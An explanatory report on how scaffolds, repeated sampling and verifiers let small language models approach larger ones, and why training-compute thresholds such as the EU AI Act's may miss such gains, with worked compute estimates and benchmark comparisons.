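# Scaffolded small models and AI capability thresholds

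## Models, scaffolds and the compute that laws count

A scaffold is the software around a language model that controls which prompts the model receives, how many times it runs, what tools it can call and which outputs reach the user. Developers use scaffolds to get better results from a model without retraining it. Some laws, including the European Union's AI Act, classify models by the amount of computation used to train them, and running a finished model in a better scaffold does not change that amount.

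Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *S\*: Test Time Scaling for Code Generation*, tested Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with and without a scaffold on 511 competition-style programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. With one attempt per problem and no scaffold, the model solved 29.4%. The scaffold collected 16 separate attempts at each problem, ran each attempt on the few example tests printed with the problem, and sent the errors back to the model for up to two rounds of repair. To choose a final answer, it ran rival programs on inputs designed to make their outputs differ and had a language model judge between the results. With the scaffold, the model solved 54.4%. A 32-billion-parameter model from the same family solved 47.4% with one attempt per problem and no scaffold.

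A small model run in a loop beat a model more than four times its size, but only because the larger model ran without the loop. With the same scaffold, the 32-billion-parameter model reached 70.1%, which restored most of the original gap.

How the loop learns that an answer is wrong also matters a great deal. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) let models repair their code up to four times on 257 short Python problems. Scores rose from 55.6% to 71.6% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and from 67.7% to 90.7% for Llama 3.3 70B. However, the same tests supplied the error messages and decided the score, and the loop stopped as soon as they passed. Li and colleagues scored on hidden tests, so their results are better evidence about a user who has no answer key.

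*Closed-loop evaluation of LLM agents for embedded software development* (2026) kept the models fixed and varied the feedback they received on 15 tasks in writing code for devices. One 35-billion-parameter model solved 4 tasks when asked once and 4 when it had to devise its own checks. It solved 8 when told whether hidden tests passed or failed, and 10 when given full feedback from those tests. A 2-billion-parameter model solved nothing in any of its 60 runs. It often failed to produce a submission that the tests could run on, so they could give it little useful feedback.

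### Model, scaffold and system

A *model* is the trained network itself, fixed once training ends. A *system* is a model together with its scaffold, its tools and its budget, meaning the number of attempts or the amount of text it may use on a task. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) classes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system, because ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) found no common distinction between the two terms, and assigned weights and source code to the model and everything else to the system.

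Most published scores measure a model together with its scaffold, even when the headline names only the model. When Qwen, Alibaba's model team, released Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B in August 2026, it reported 86.6 for its own model on Terminal Bench 2.1, a test of work at the command line, and 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Qwen's model ran in a scaffold called Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol ran in another called Codex. (Developers often call a scaffold a "harness".) On a different coding benchmark, Qwen tried its model in two scaffolds and reported the better result. This is ordinary practice and Qwen is open about it, but a two-point difference between models may be due to their scaffolds.

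### What a model is made of

A language model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength called a *weight*. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the network predicts its training data well. *Parameters* are all the numbers adjusted during training, and nearly all of them are weights. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters. Qwen3-8B, the small model used as an example below, has 8.2 billion parameters, according to Qwen.

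Text goes in and out of the network as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. The Qwen3 models have a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens. A model generates its answer one token at a time and runs the network again for each, so a longer answer takes more compute.

A "mixture of experts" model uses only some of its parameters for each token, because parts of each layer consist of many parallel blocks and the network sends each token through only a few. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a flagship model with 128 such blocks per layer, of which 8 work on any given token. It has 235 billion *total* parameters and 22 billion *active* ones. The newer Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion total and 95 billion active. Running such a model takes enough memory for all its parameters, but the arithmetic per token depends on the active number. A quoted size that doesn't specify total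 or active parameters can therefore mislead by a factor of ten or more.

A model has *open weights* if anyone can download, run and modify it. All the Qwen models named here have open weights. Anyone with the weights can build any scaffold around the model and use any amount of compute to run it without the developer knowing, and the developer cannot recall the model afterwards. Arguments about scaffolded small models are therefore mostly about open ones.

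A *reasoning model* is trained to write out intermediate steps, often thousands of tokens of them, before it answers. Like a scaffold, this uses more computation on each question. But developers use compute during training to build the behavior into the model's weights, so it works without a scaffold when a user types a question. Qwen3-8B can answer with or without these steps, so even a comparison of two models without scaffolds has to specify which mode was on.

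### Two rules of thumb

Compute is measured in floating-point operations (*FLOP*), each a single addition or multiplication of the kind computers use for decimal numbers. *Training compute* is the total number used to produce a model's weights, and *inference compute* is the number used to run the finished model.

Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, set out where the standard estimates come from. When one token passes through the network, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so the pass costs about 2 FLOP per parameter. Training needs that forward pass and then a backward pass, which works out how each parameter ought to change and costs about twice as much again. That makes 6 FLOP per parameter for every training token. With P for parameters and D for the number of training tokens:

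- training compute ≈ 6 × P × D
- inference compute ≈ 2 × P for each token

The Qwen Team trained all the Qwen3 models, including Qwen3-8B, on about 36 trillion tokens. If we round Qwen3-8B to 8 billion parameters, its training compute is 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²), or about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Leaving out the parameters that only translate tokens into numbers lowers this to 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a difference that does not matter here. Heim and Koessler calculate that an NVIDIA A100, a widely used AI chip, performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at its theoretical top speed. At that speed, the training run would take about 9,000 A100s one week. In practice it would take longer, because no chip runs at its theoretical top speed.

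A million tokens of inference takes 2 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁶, or 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, which the same chip could do in under a minute. Dividing the training rule by the inference rule cancels P, so inference compute matches training compute only after 3 × D tokens, or about 10¹⁴ for this model. A scaffold that used a million tokens per task would reach that total after roughly 100 million tasks.

An amount of compute that seems large for a single task is therefore tiny compared with the training run. Letting a small model try a problem hundreds of times adds perhaps a hundred-millionth to the compute used to train it. But Ellis-Mohr and colleagues point out that for leading models, total inference compute across all users often far exceeds training compute.

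The second rule also gives an estimate of how much compute the small model used to beat the large one's accuracy in the coding result above. Per token, the 7-billion-parameter model uses a bit less than a quarter of the compute that its 32-billion-parameter sibling uses. But the loop had it write at least 16 programs per problem, and up to 48 if every attempt went through both repairs. If the programs were of similar length, the small model used about 3.5 to 10 times as much inference compute as the large one did in its single try, before counting the final selection.

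Both rules are approximations. Among other things, they ignore the operations a network uses to relate each new token to the tokens before it, which increase with the length of the text. For Qwen3-8B, the formula in Ellis-Mohr and colleagues gives about 2% extra operations per token after a thousand tokens and about 60% extra after 32,000. A scaffold that keeps a long record of earlier steps in the prompt can therefore use well over 2 × P operations per token.

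For mixture-of-experts models, P must be the number of active parameters. For the Qwen3 flagship, the training formula gives 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP with its 22 billion active parameters, below the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵. Using all 235 billion parameters would wrongly put the model above the threshold, at 5.1 × 10²⁵.

### Why lawmakers count training compute

Lawmakers want to single out the models that can do dangerous things. They chose training compute as a proxy mainly because of *scaling laws*, which are observed relationships between the size of a training run and the quality of the result. A common form is L = E + A/Pᵅ + B/Dᵝ, where L is the model's error in predicting text, E is the part of the error that no model can remove, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to experiments. More parameters (P) or more data (D) reduce error, and models with less error tend to be more capable. Developers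 have to plan P and D before training, so they know the compute early and legal duties can apply before a model exists. Compute is also easy to measure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept the 6 × P × D formula as one method for standard designs, alongside a calculation from chips and hours, and require estimates to be accurate only to within 30%. Heim and Koessler add that training compute is hard to game, because a developer who cuts it without changing methods gets a weaker model, and that it rises with spending, so a high threshold spares small firms.

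The Qwen models show that training compute is a better yardstick than size. The Qwen Team report that Qwen3-8B in its base form, before the final stages of training, performs about as well as the older Qwen2.5-14B, which had nearly twice the parameters but half the training tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, and by that measure the two training runs are within about 15% of each other. The same holds for the other four pairs the team lists. The match is suggestive rather than exact, since the data also improved between generations, but a rule based on parameters alone would have ranked these models wrongly.

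Still, training compute is only an indirect measure of risk. Heim and Koessler explain that compute correlates with prediction error, error with capability, and capability with risk, each imperfectly. The Qwen Team improved its smaller models, including Qwen3-8B, by *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Commission's guidelines let a developer leave out the compute used to train the stronger model, so the smaller model's total can omit some of the compute that its capabilities depend on.

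Laws and company policies use two kinds of threshold that are easy to confuse. A *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute above which a duty or presumption applies. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" at 10²⁵ FLOP. Qwen3-8B's training used about a sixth of that. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Qwen3-8B is small compared with those runs, which would have used about sixty times its training compute or more. A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, at which a developer or regulator requires safeguards. Checking a compute threshold takes arithmetic, while checking a capability threshold takes tests in which somebody has to decide how hard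 to push the model.

Heim and Koessler recommend first using compute as an "initial filter" to identify models that need a closer look, then using capability tests to determine which safeguards those models need. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) takes the same position and argues that compute is too rough a guide for deciding whether a risky activity may go ahead.

The order of the compute filter and the capability test matters for scaffolds. The filter comes first and measures only the model, and a scaffold can make a system more capable without adding to the model's training compute. The capability test always measures a system, because testers have to run the model inside some loop with some budget, so the result can reflect a good scaffold. But if a model falls below the compute line, the law may never require the test that would have revealed what the model can do inside a good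 loop. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, thinks this gap could undo the whole approach.

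## What it takes to show that a small model matches a large one

Ord's worry is serious only to the extent that scaffolded small models can catch up with large ones. Researchers use "match" for at least four different results, and evidence for one can be weak evidence for the others.

### Four meanings of "match"

A system built on a small model matches one built on a large model if its result is no worse by more than some margin, ideally one that the testers chose beforehand. The four claims differ in which result they compare:

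- *Equal on one task*: both systems succeed equally often at a single task.
- *Equal on a benchmark*: both have the same average success rate over a fixed list of tasks.
- *Equal across a domain*: the averages would stay equal on any fair sample of work from a field, including tasks that no benchmark contains.
- *Equal in what a user can achieve*: people get as much done, equally well, with either system for the same time and money.

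Suppose an accounting firm compares a small model in a scaffold with a large model and finds that they are equal only at pairing invoices with payments. Both do this correctly 95% of the time, because a script in the small model's scaffold does most of the pairing. On a benchmark of 20 bookkeeping tasks, including this one, the small system averages 60% and the large one 80%. On the firm's real work, where clients lose receipts and switch software halfway through the year, the figures are 35% and 70%. The small system's wrong answers also sound as confident as its right ones, so a bookkeeper who uses it has to check everything and finishes 8 accounts a day instead of 15.

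Equal benchmark scores can also be misleading, since two systems can both score 50% by solving opposite halves of the benchmark. Even among the strongest models, the ranking depends on the field. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, reports on its page *AI software progress* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics benchmarks in September 2026 but not on software engineering.

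Evidence about users is rarer because it takes experiments on people. Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, had 300 professional translators work with one of 13 language models or with none. Each tenfold increase in the model's training compute made them 12.3% faster, and the gains were four times larger for less skilled translators. In a second paper with the same main title, Merali (2025) tested over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, and found smaller gains on work that required the model to use tools. Both experiments compared models, so showing that a scaffold makes a small model as useful as a large one would require the same kind of experiment on scaffolded systems.

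### Six controls

A comparison is good evidence that scaffolding closed a gap only if:

1. the large model gets a scaffold too;
2. both sides have the same budget;
3. the large model is a current one;
4. the tasks are new to the models and to whoever built the scaffold;
5. the result is clear enough that sampling error can't explain it;
6. no hint in the prompt or scaffold carries the answer.

*Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) observes that published comparisons usually vary either the scaffold or the model while holding the other fixed.

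Three studies show what difference this makes. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had various models write scaffolds for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, which answered 3,900 questions about what people in short scenarios believe or want. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to tune scaffolds for small open models on seven kinds of routine work, such as approving budgets and testing websites. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) gave models up to 32 tries at each of 100 command-line tasks and counted a task as solved if any try passed. The table lists their results alongside those of the coding experiment from the previous section.

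| Small model v large model | Small, basic setup | Small, full scaffold | Large, basic setup | Large, full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B v 32B, coding problems | 29.4% | 54.4% | 47.4% | 70.1% |
| Tmax-9B v GLM-5.2, command line (Suvarna and colleagues) | 55.1% | 84.0% | 72.8% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini v GPT-5.4, beliefs and goals (Qian and colleagues) | 48.8% | 91.2% | 61.9% | not reported |
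| Gemma 4 26B v Gemini 3.1 Pro, routine work (Yang and colleagues) | 31.4% | 80.2% | 89.7% | not reported |

In three of the four rows, the small model in a full scaffold beats the large model in a basic setup. In the two rows where the large model also gets the full scaffold, it beats the small model.

The gap shrinks in both of those rows, but the test may be part of the reason. Scores can't exceed 100%, so those of strong systems cluster near the top. Using one scaffold designed by people, Qian and colleagues report scores of 93.9% for GPT-5.4-mini and 94.1% for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, up from 48.8% and 76.1% without it. With the scaffold, the two models may be equally good at these questions, or the questions may be too easy to tell them apart.

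Researchers disagree about how much the scaffold matters relative to the model. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that the scaffold often matters more on long tasks, at least among leading models of similar strength. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, six such models scored within 4.9 points of each other in the same scaffold, while changing the scaffold moved Claude Opus 4.5's score by 9.5 points. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) tested a wider range of models, from Claude Opus 4.6 down to GPT-5 nano, and found that the spread between models was 5.2 times the spread between scaffolds. Both findings can be right, because a scaffold can determine which of two similar models scores higher, but the gap between a small model and a frontier model is usually larger.

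Zhang and colleagues consider a test fair if it runs every model in one fixed scaffold or runs every combination of model and scaffold. The second design is better for small models, because a scaffold that suits one model can work poorly for another. Yang and colleagues found that one of their small models struggled with file-editing tools and another sometimes wrote its tool requests in the wrong format.

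Equal budgets can mean equal tries, equal compute or equal money. In the command-line row, both models get 32 tries, which favors GLM-5.2 if each of its tries costs more. In the routine-work row, Gemma cost 7 cents per task and Gemini $1.74, so Gemma could have made about 24 attempts for the price of one by Gemini. But Yang and colleagues also budgeted $60 to find a good scaffold for each pairing of a small model and a task. A firm with thousands of similar tasks can easily afford that, but it is a lot for somebody with one.

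Whether a small model matches a large one can depend on which large model is chosen for the comparison. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a harder set of command-line tasks, Tmax-9B solved 61.8% in 32 tries and GLM-5.2 solved 62.3% in one. Suvarna and colleagues class GLM-5.2 as a frontier model because it is among the strongest with open weights. By that standard, one could say that a 9-billion-parameter model matched the frontier, although they also report that the best systems on the benchmark's leaderboard reach 87.4%.

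Hiding the test questions does not guarantee that the tasks are new to the scaffold. Qian and colleagues let the scaffold-writing models see 5% of the questions with their answers and kept the rest hidden. Scores on the hidden questions were only about 2 points lower on average, so they did not come just from memorized answers. But the hidden questions came from the same four benchmarks, and the scaffold-writing models found rules that fit those benchmarks. In the best run, ordinary code written by GPT-5.5 answered 86% of the questions without any reasoning by GPT-5.4-mini, and in three other high-scoring runs the share was 98% or more. The 91.2% in the table is therefore mostly the score of a program that a stronger model wrote. When GPT-5.4-mini wrote its own scaffolds, it averaged 68.1%.

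The tuned scaffolds in Yang and colleagues also contain knowledge of the task, including step-by-step plans and a shortened list of tools. A business that repeats one workflow can reasonably use them. But when the researchers mixed more kinds of workflow into two of their tasks, accuracy with tuned scaffolds fell from 89.1% to 68.0%, which weakens a claim about a whole domain. A prompt can also reveal the answer more directly, for example by pointing to the faulty lines of a program. Hints of that kind are part of the later dispute over software vulnerabilities.

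Sampling error is the easiest control to check. If a system succeeds on a share *p* of *n* tasks, the standard error of its score is roughly √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For the coding row above, with 511 problems, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 3 points. The 7-point lead of the scaffolded 7-billion-parameter model over the plain 32-billion-parameter one is a bit more than twice that, so it is probably real. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has only 89 tasks, and there the standard error of a difference between two systems near 87% is about 5 points. The 2-point gap between Qwen3.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the previous section says very little about which is better. (These estimates treat the two scores as independent. Testers who compare the systems task by task can do better.)

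Showing that two models perform equally well takes more data than showing that they differ. Tuned Gemma scored 98.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 97.3% on 60 budget-approval test tasks, which each system attempted three times. The 95% margin of error on that difference is roughly 3 to 5 points, so the small model could be slightly better or a few points worse.

### Other reasons small models are strong

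Even without a scaffold, a small model can beat a larger one. *Does Reasoning Require Scale?*, an essay from February 2026, reports that MobileLLM-R1, with 950 million parameters, scored 15.5% on AIME, a high-school mathematics competition. OLMo-2, with 1.48 billion parameters, scored 0.6%. The essay attributes the difference to distillation, which was used to train MobileLLM-R1 but not OLMo-2, a general-purpose model.

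Longer training on better data has a similar effect, as with the Qwen3 models in the previous section. Tmax-9B is Qwen3.5-9B with further training for command-line work. In the same scaffold, with one try per task, the extra training raised the score from 42.0% to 55.1%. With 32 tries, Suvarna and colleagues found that the original model solved 85.0% of the tasks and the retrained one 84.0%. On those tasks, training seems to have made the model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. On the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, the retrained model still led by 5.6 points after 32 tries, so extra tries did not fully replace the training there.

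To separate a scaffold's effect from that of training, a tester has to run the same weights with and without the scaffold. Comparing a scaffolded model from this year with an unscaffolded one from two years ago mixes the scaffold's effect with two years of improvements in training.

When a small model is newer than the large one it is compared with, the years between their releases can matter a lot. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) measured how much ability developers fit into each parameter. It defined a model's *capability density* as its effective size divided by its actual size, where effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score. Among 29 open models on five benchmarks, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. At that pace, density would rise about twelvefold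 in a year, and a new 8-billion-parameter model would match a year-old model with about 100 billion parameters.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested whether the densing law also holds for stored facts, using 1,400 questions that ranged from well known to very obscure. Across 100 open models, accuracy at a given size rose by about 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The law predicts about 1.3 points a month. Li argues that better training can compress skills such as reasoning into fewer parameters, but a fact such as a founding date cannot be worked out and has to be stored. So a new small model may equal an old large one on reasoning benchmarks and still know far less. A scaffold with a search engine can supply some of the missing facts without changing the model.

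Other estimates measure progress by training compute instead of size. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates, as a best guess, that the compute needed for a fixed level of ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. It credits much of this to better data, including synthetic data and distillation. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the research nonprofit MIRI, puts the fall at 16 to 60 times a year. One commenter on the forum LessWrong called MIRI's estimate too high, partly because developers are more likely to have tuned newer models to the benchmarks. These estimates vary too widely for anyone to subtract "normal progress" from a small model's score and credit the rest to its scaffold.

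### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a coding test are not the same amount of improvement. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted such gains into a common unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*. This is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement as a technique. The calculation has four steps:

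1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure its score with the technique.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the technique would need to reach the second score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The third step is the difficult one because a model with exactly the right training compute rarely exists. One solution is to find a larger plain model that the improved small model beats, which gives a lower bound on the gain. Another is to assume that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. If multiplying compute by *k* adds *s* points and the technique adds *g* points, the gain is *k* to the power *g*/*s*.

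In the Qwen2.5-Coder results, the larger model scored 18 points higher than the smaller one and, if both trained on the same amount of data, used about 4.6 times the compute. The scaffold added 25 points to the small model, a compute-equivalent gain of 4.6^(25/18), or about 8. It added 22.7 points to the large model, a gain of about 7. These figures are rough because they come from a line through two points, but they show how a scaffold can be worth about eight times the training compute to a small model and still leave it behind a large model with the same scaffold.

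Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other papers, mostly on models of the GPT-3 era, and ran no experiments of their own. Most of the techniques they studied improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. Several of those selected below change the model's weights, so they are not scaffolds.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Inference compute per answer | Changes the model's weights? |
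|---|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one benchmark, about 2 on others | 5 to 50 times | no |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times | no |
| An agent that searches through many attempts | over 10 on coding | about 80 times | no |
| A trained verifier choosing among 100 answers | over 26 on mathematics | 200 times | no, but the verifier needs training |
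| Training a model to use tools such as a calculator | over 20 on facts and mathematics, none on translation | unchanged | yes |
| Training on a stronger model's answers | about 10 | unchanged | yes |

The agent row has the flaw described earlier. GPT-3.5 in the agent scaffold beat GPT-4 with a basic prompt, and the figure of 10 is a guess at how many times more compute was used to train GPT-4 than GPT-3.5.

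Newer work has extended the measure. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates a gain of about 10 for early reasoning models, which a later section examines. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats the gain as dependent on training compute, because a technique can help a large model more than a small one. According to Epoch AI's summary of that paper, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, had a gain over the older LSTM design of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A gain measured on a small model therefore can't simply be applied to a large one.

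A single average also hides differences between tasks. Tool training gave the same improvement as 20 times the training compute on some benchmarks, but no improvement on translation. Extra training compute tends to improve a model at many things, so a model that gets that improvement from a calculator is not equivalent to one trained with 20 times the compute.

The figure is also larger for tasks where extra training helps less. Suppose a scaffold adds 6 points on each of two benchmarks. If ten times the training compute adds 20 points on the first benchmark, the scaffold's gain there is about 2. If the same increase in compute adds only 2 points on the second, the gain there is 1,000. For tasks that no bare model can do at any size, such as running laboratory equipment, C′ does not exist, which is why Davidson and colleagues give no figure for many agent scaffolds.

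## Repeated attempts and checking

Most of the scaffolds described so far run the model many times on a task and then select one attempt. This helps a small model only if at least one attempt is correct and the scaffold can identify a correct one.

### Coverage

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software that runs it normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A scaffold that sends the same prompt *k* times therefore usually gets *k* different attempts. It can choose among them in three ways:

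- *Majority voting* keeps the most common final answer. This works for answers that are easy to compare, such as numbers, but not for essays.
- *A learned scorer*, which is a second model trained to rate answers, gives each attempt a mark, and the scaffold keeps the highest.
- *A hard test*, such as a unit test for a program or a proof checker for a proof, accepts or rejects each attempt, and the scaffold keeps one that passes.

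Scorers and hard tests are both *verifiers*, a term for anything that judges whether an output is correct.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. All *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With *p* = 0.05 and *k* = 50, that is about 92%. With *p* = 0.001, 50 attempts give a 5% chance, and reaching 92% takes about 2,500 attempts.

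*Coverage* is the share of tasks for which at least one of several attempts is correct. The 32-try command-line scores from Suvarna and colleagues are coverage figures.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the coverage of Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2B rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. On MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. Coverage often followed the curve *c* ≈ exp(*a* × *k*ᵇ), where *k* is the number of attempts and *a* and *b* are fitted to each model and task. Over long stretches of that curve, each tenfold increase in attempts adds a roughly constant number of percentage points.

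Repeated sampling can't help when a model has almost no chance of solving a problem on any single attempt. Brown and colleagues also tested the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and none of them solved a single CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts. They suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code.

Coverage also overstates ability when answers are easy to guess. On a multiple-choice test with ten options, random guessing reaches 99.5% coverage after 50 attempts. To check for this, Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers that Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave to grade-school mathematics problems, and found it valid in over 90% of cases. They report no such check for a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. Its coverage on MATH rose from 0.27% to 57% over 10,000 attempts, and some of that increase is probably due to lucky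 guesses.

### Picking the right attempt

Coverage is what a system would score if it always recognized a correct attempt. Without a definitive test of correctness, real systems score far lower. As the number of attempts increased to 10,000, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage on MATH rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the best score Brown and colleagues got by choosing one answer per problem rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. They tried majority voting, selection by an 8-billion-parameter scoring model, and voting weighted by that model's scores, and all three leveled off at around 100 attempts.

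Accuracy from voting levels off because more votes only make it clearer which answer the model gives most often. If 30% of attempts are right and the wrong ones are scattered over many answers, voting picks the right answer. But if 40% of attempts give the same wrong answer, voting picks that one, and a larger sample makes this more certain.

More sophisticated ways of counting votes have helped only a little. Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, had Qwen3-1.7B answer 12,032 multiple-choice questions 128 times each, and split the attempts on each question into 16 groups of eight. A majority vote among the groups scored 40.7%. A method that moved votes from groups that disagreed internally to groups with similar reasoning scored 42.2%. Picking a correct group whenever there was one would have scored 44.7%.

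Hard tests do much better, but most of them sometimes accept a wrong answer. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones. If a model with *p* = 0.05 makes 10,000 attempts, 500 are right and the verifier accepts 450 of them. It also accepts 190 of the 9,500 wrong ones, so about 70% of accepted answers are right. If *p* = 0.001, the verifier accepts 9 right answers and about 200 wrong ones, and only about 4% of accepted answers are right. (The same arithmetic produces false alarms when a model scans code for rare vulnerabilities.)

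More attempts make the verifier more likely to accept an answer, but they don't make the accepted answer more likely to be right. At *p* = 0.001, most accepted answers are right only if the verifier accepts fewer than about 1 in 1,100 wrong answers. A small model on a hard task therefore needs a much better verifier than a large model does.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested this on two sets of simple Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP. Each has a short list of original tests and a much longer list that other researchers added later. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as the verifier and the longer list to check which accepted programs were correct. Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the original tests but failed the longer list. For some of them, a program that had passed the original tests was still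 less likely to be correct than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so they can't catch up by resampling, however many attempts they make.

They also gave each accepted program a value: +1 if it was right, and a penalty if it was wrong. Even when they ignored the computation used, the best number of attempts was often below 10. Problems that remain unsolved after several attempts tend to be hard, so programs accepted later are more often wrong. When the penalty for a wrong program was larger than the value of a right one, the best number of attempts for some weak models was zero.

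I think the result is sound, but it sets a limit for a particular model with a particular set of tests. Stroebl and colleagues note that the effect came largely from problems with poor tests. In the coding experiment by Li and colleagues, the small model with imperfect checks still beat a single attempt by a larger model from the same family on hidden tests.

A better verifier raises the limit. If a second check has the same error rates as the first but errs independently, requiring both to accept raises the share of accepted answers that are right from 4% to 67% at *p* = 0.001. Running the same unit tests twice doesn't help, because the same wrong program passes again. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) applies the idea to language models that judge other models' work. It reports that judging several times, using a finer scale and splitting the judgment into separate criteria all make the verifier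 more accurate and improve the final choice.

Tests can also reject correct programs. When Brown and colleagues ran the CodeContests tests on solutions that the benchmark lists as correct, at least one solution failed for 35 of 122 problems. In SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, 11.3% of problems had tests that gave different results on different runs of the same program. With such inconsistent tests, making more attempts raises the chance that a faulty program will pass.

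### Small models against much larger ones

The best-known claims that small models can beat much larger ones come from 2024 and early 2025. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared a version of Google's PaLM 2 with a model about 14 times larger on 500 MATH problems. The small model could search using a scorer that rated each step, or revise its answer several times, while the large model answered once.

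Snell and colleagues compared a small model with a larger one at equal total compute, counting both training and inference. If the larger model has *M* times the parameters and the same training data, the small model can use *M* + 3(*M* − 1)/*R* times its normal inference compute, where *R* is the number of tokens the model will generate over its lifetime divided by the number it was trained on. With *M* = 14, the small model gets about 260 times its normal inference compute under light use (*R* = 0.16), but only about 16 times under heavy use (*R* = 22).

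The small model generally did better on easy and medium questions and under light use. The large model generally did better under heavy use and on the hardest questions, where extra attempts and revisions barely helped the small model. Scaffolding alone did not produce these results, since Snell and colleagues also trained the small model to revise its answers and the scorer to judge them.

Brown and colleagues matched the models only on inference compute. For the same number of operations, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had higher coverage than the 70-billion-parameter version on two sets of math word problems and one set of formal proofs, but the larger model was almost always better on CodeContests. Of the three sets where the small model did better, only the formal proofs came with a checker that could identify the correct attempts.

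They also compared prices on SWE-bench Lite, with all models in the same scaffold. Five attempts per problem by DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 29.6% of problems for $10.80 in total. One attempt by GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39, and one by Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. With 250 attempts, the DeepSeek model reached 56%, above the best published single-attempt result at the time, 43%. But the same tests both picked out the successful attempts and scored them, so a programmer fixing a new bug could not expect the same result.

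*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* by Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tests several kinds of search, including one in which a scorer rates partial solutions after every step and the model continues only from the best ones. The table shows the percentage of 500 MATH problems that each model solved.

| Model | One answer | Majority vote | Search with a scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26.0 | 39.0 | 66.2 |
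| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 31.6 | 47.2 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.8 | 83.6 | 91.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 83.8 | 87.2 | 91.8 |

On MATH, the 1-billion-parameter Llama scored 72.2% with 512 samples per problem, and Llama 3.1 405B scored 71.4% with one. The difference is four problems, well within sampling error. On AIME 2024, a harder competition with 30 problems, the small model solved 3 and the large one 7. A 3-billion-parameter Llama beat Llama 405B on both tests, scoring 75.6% on MATH and solving 9 AIME problems.

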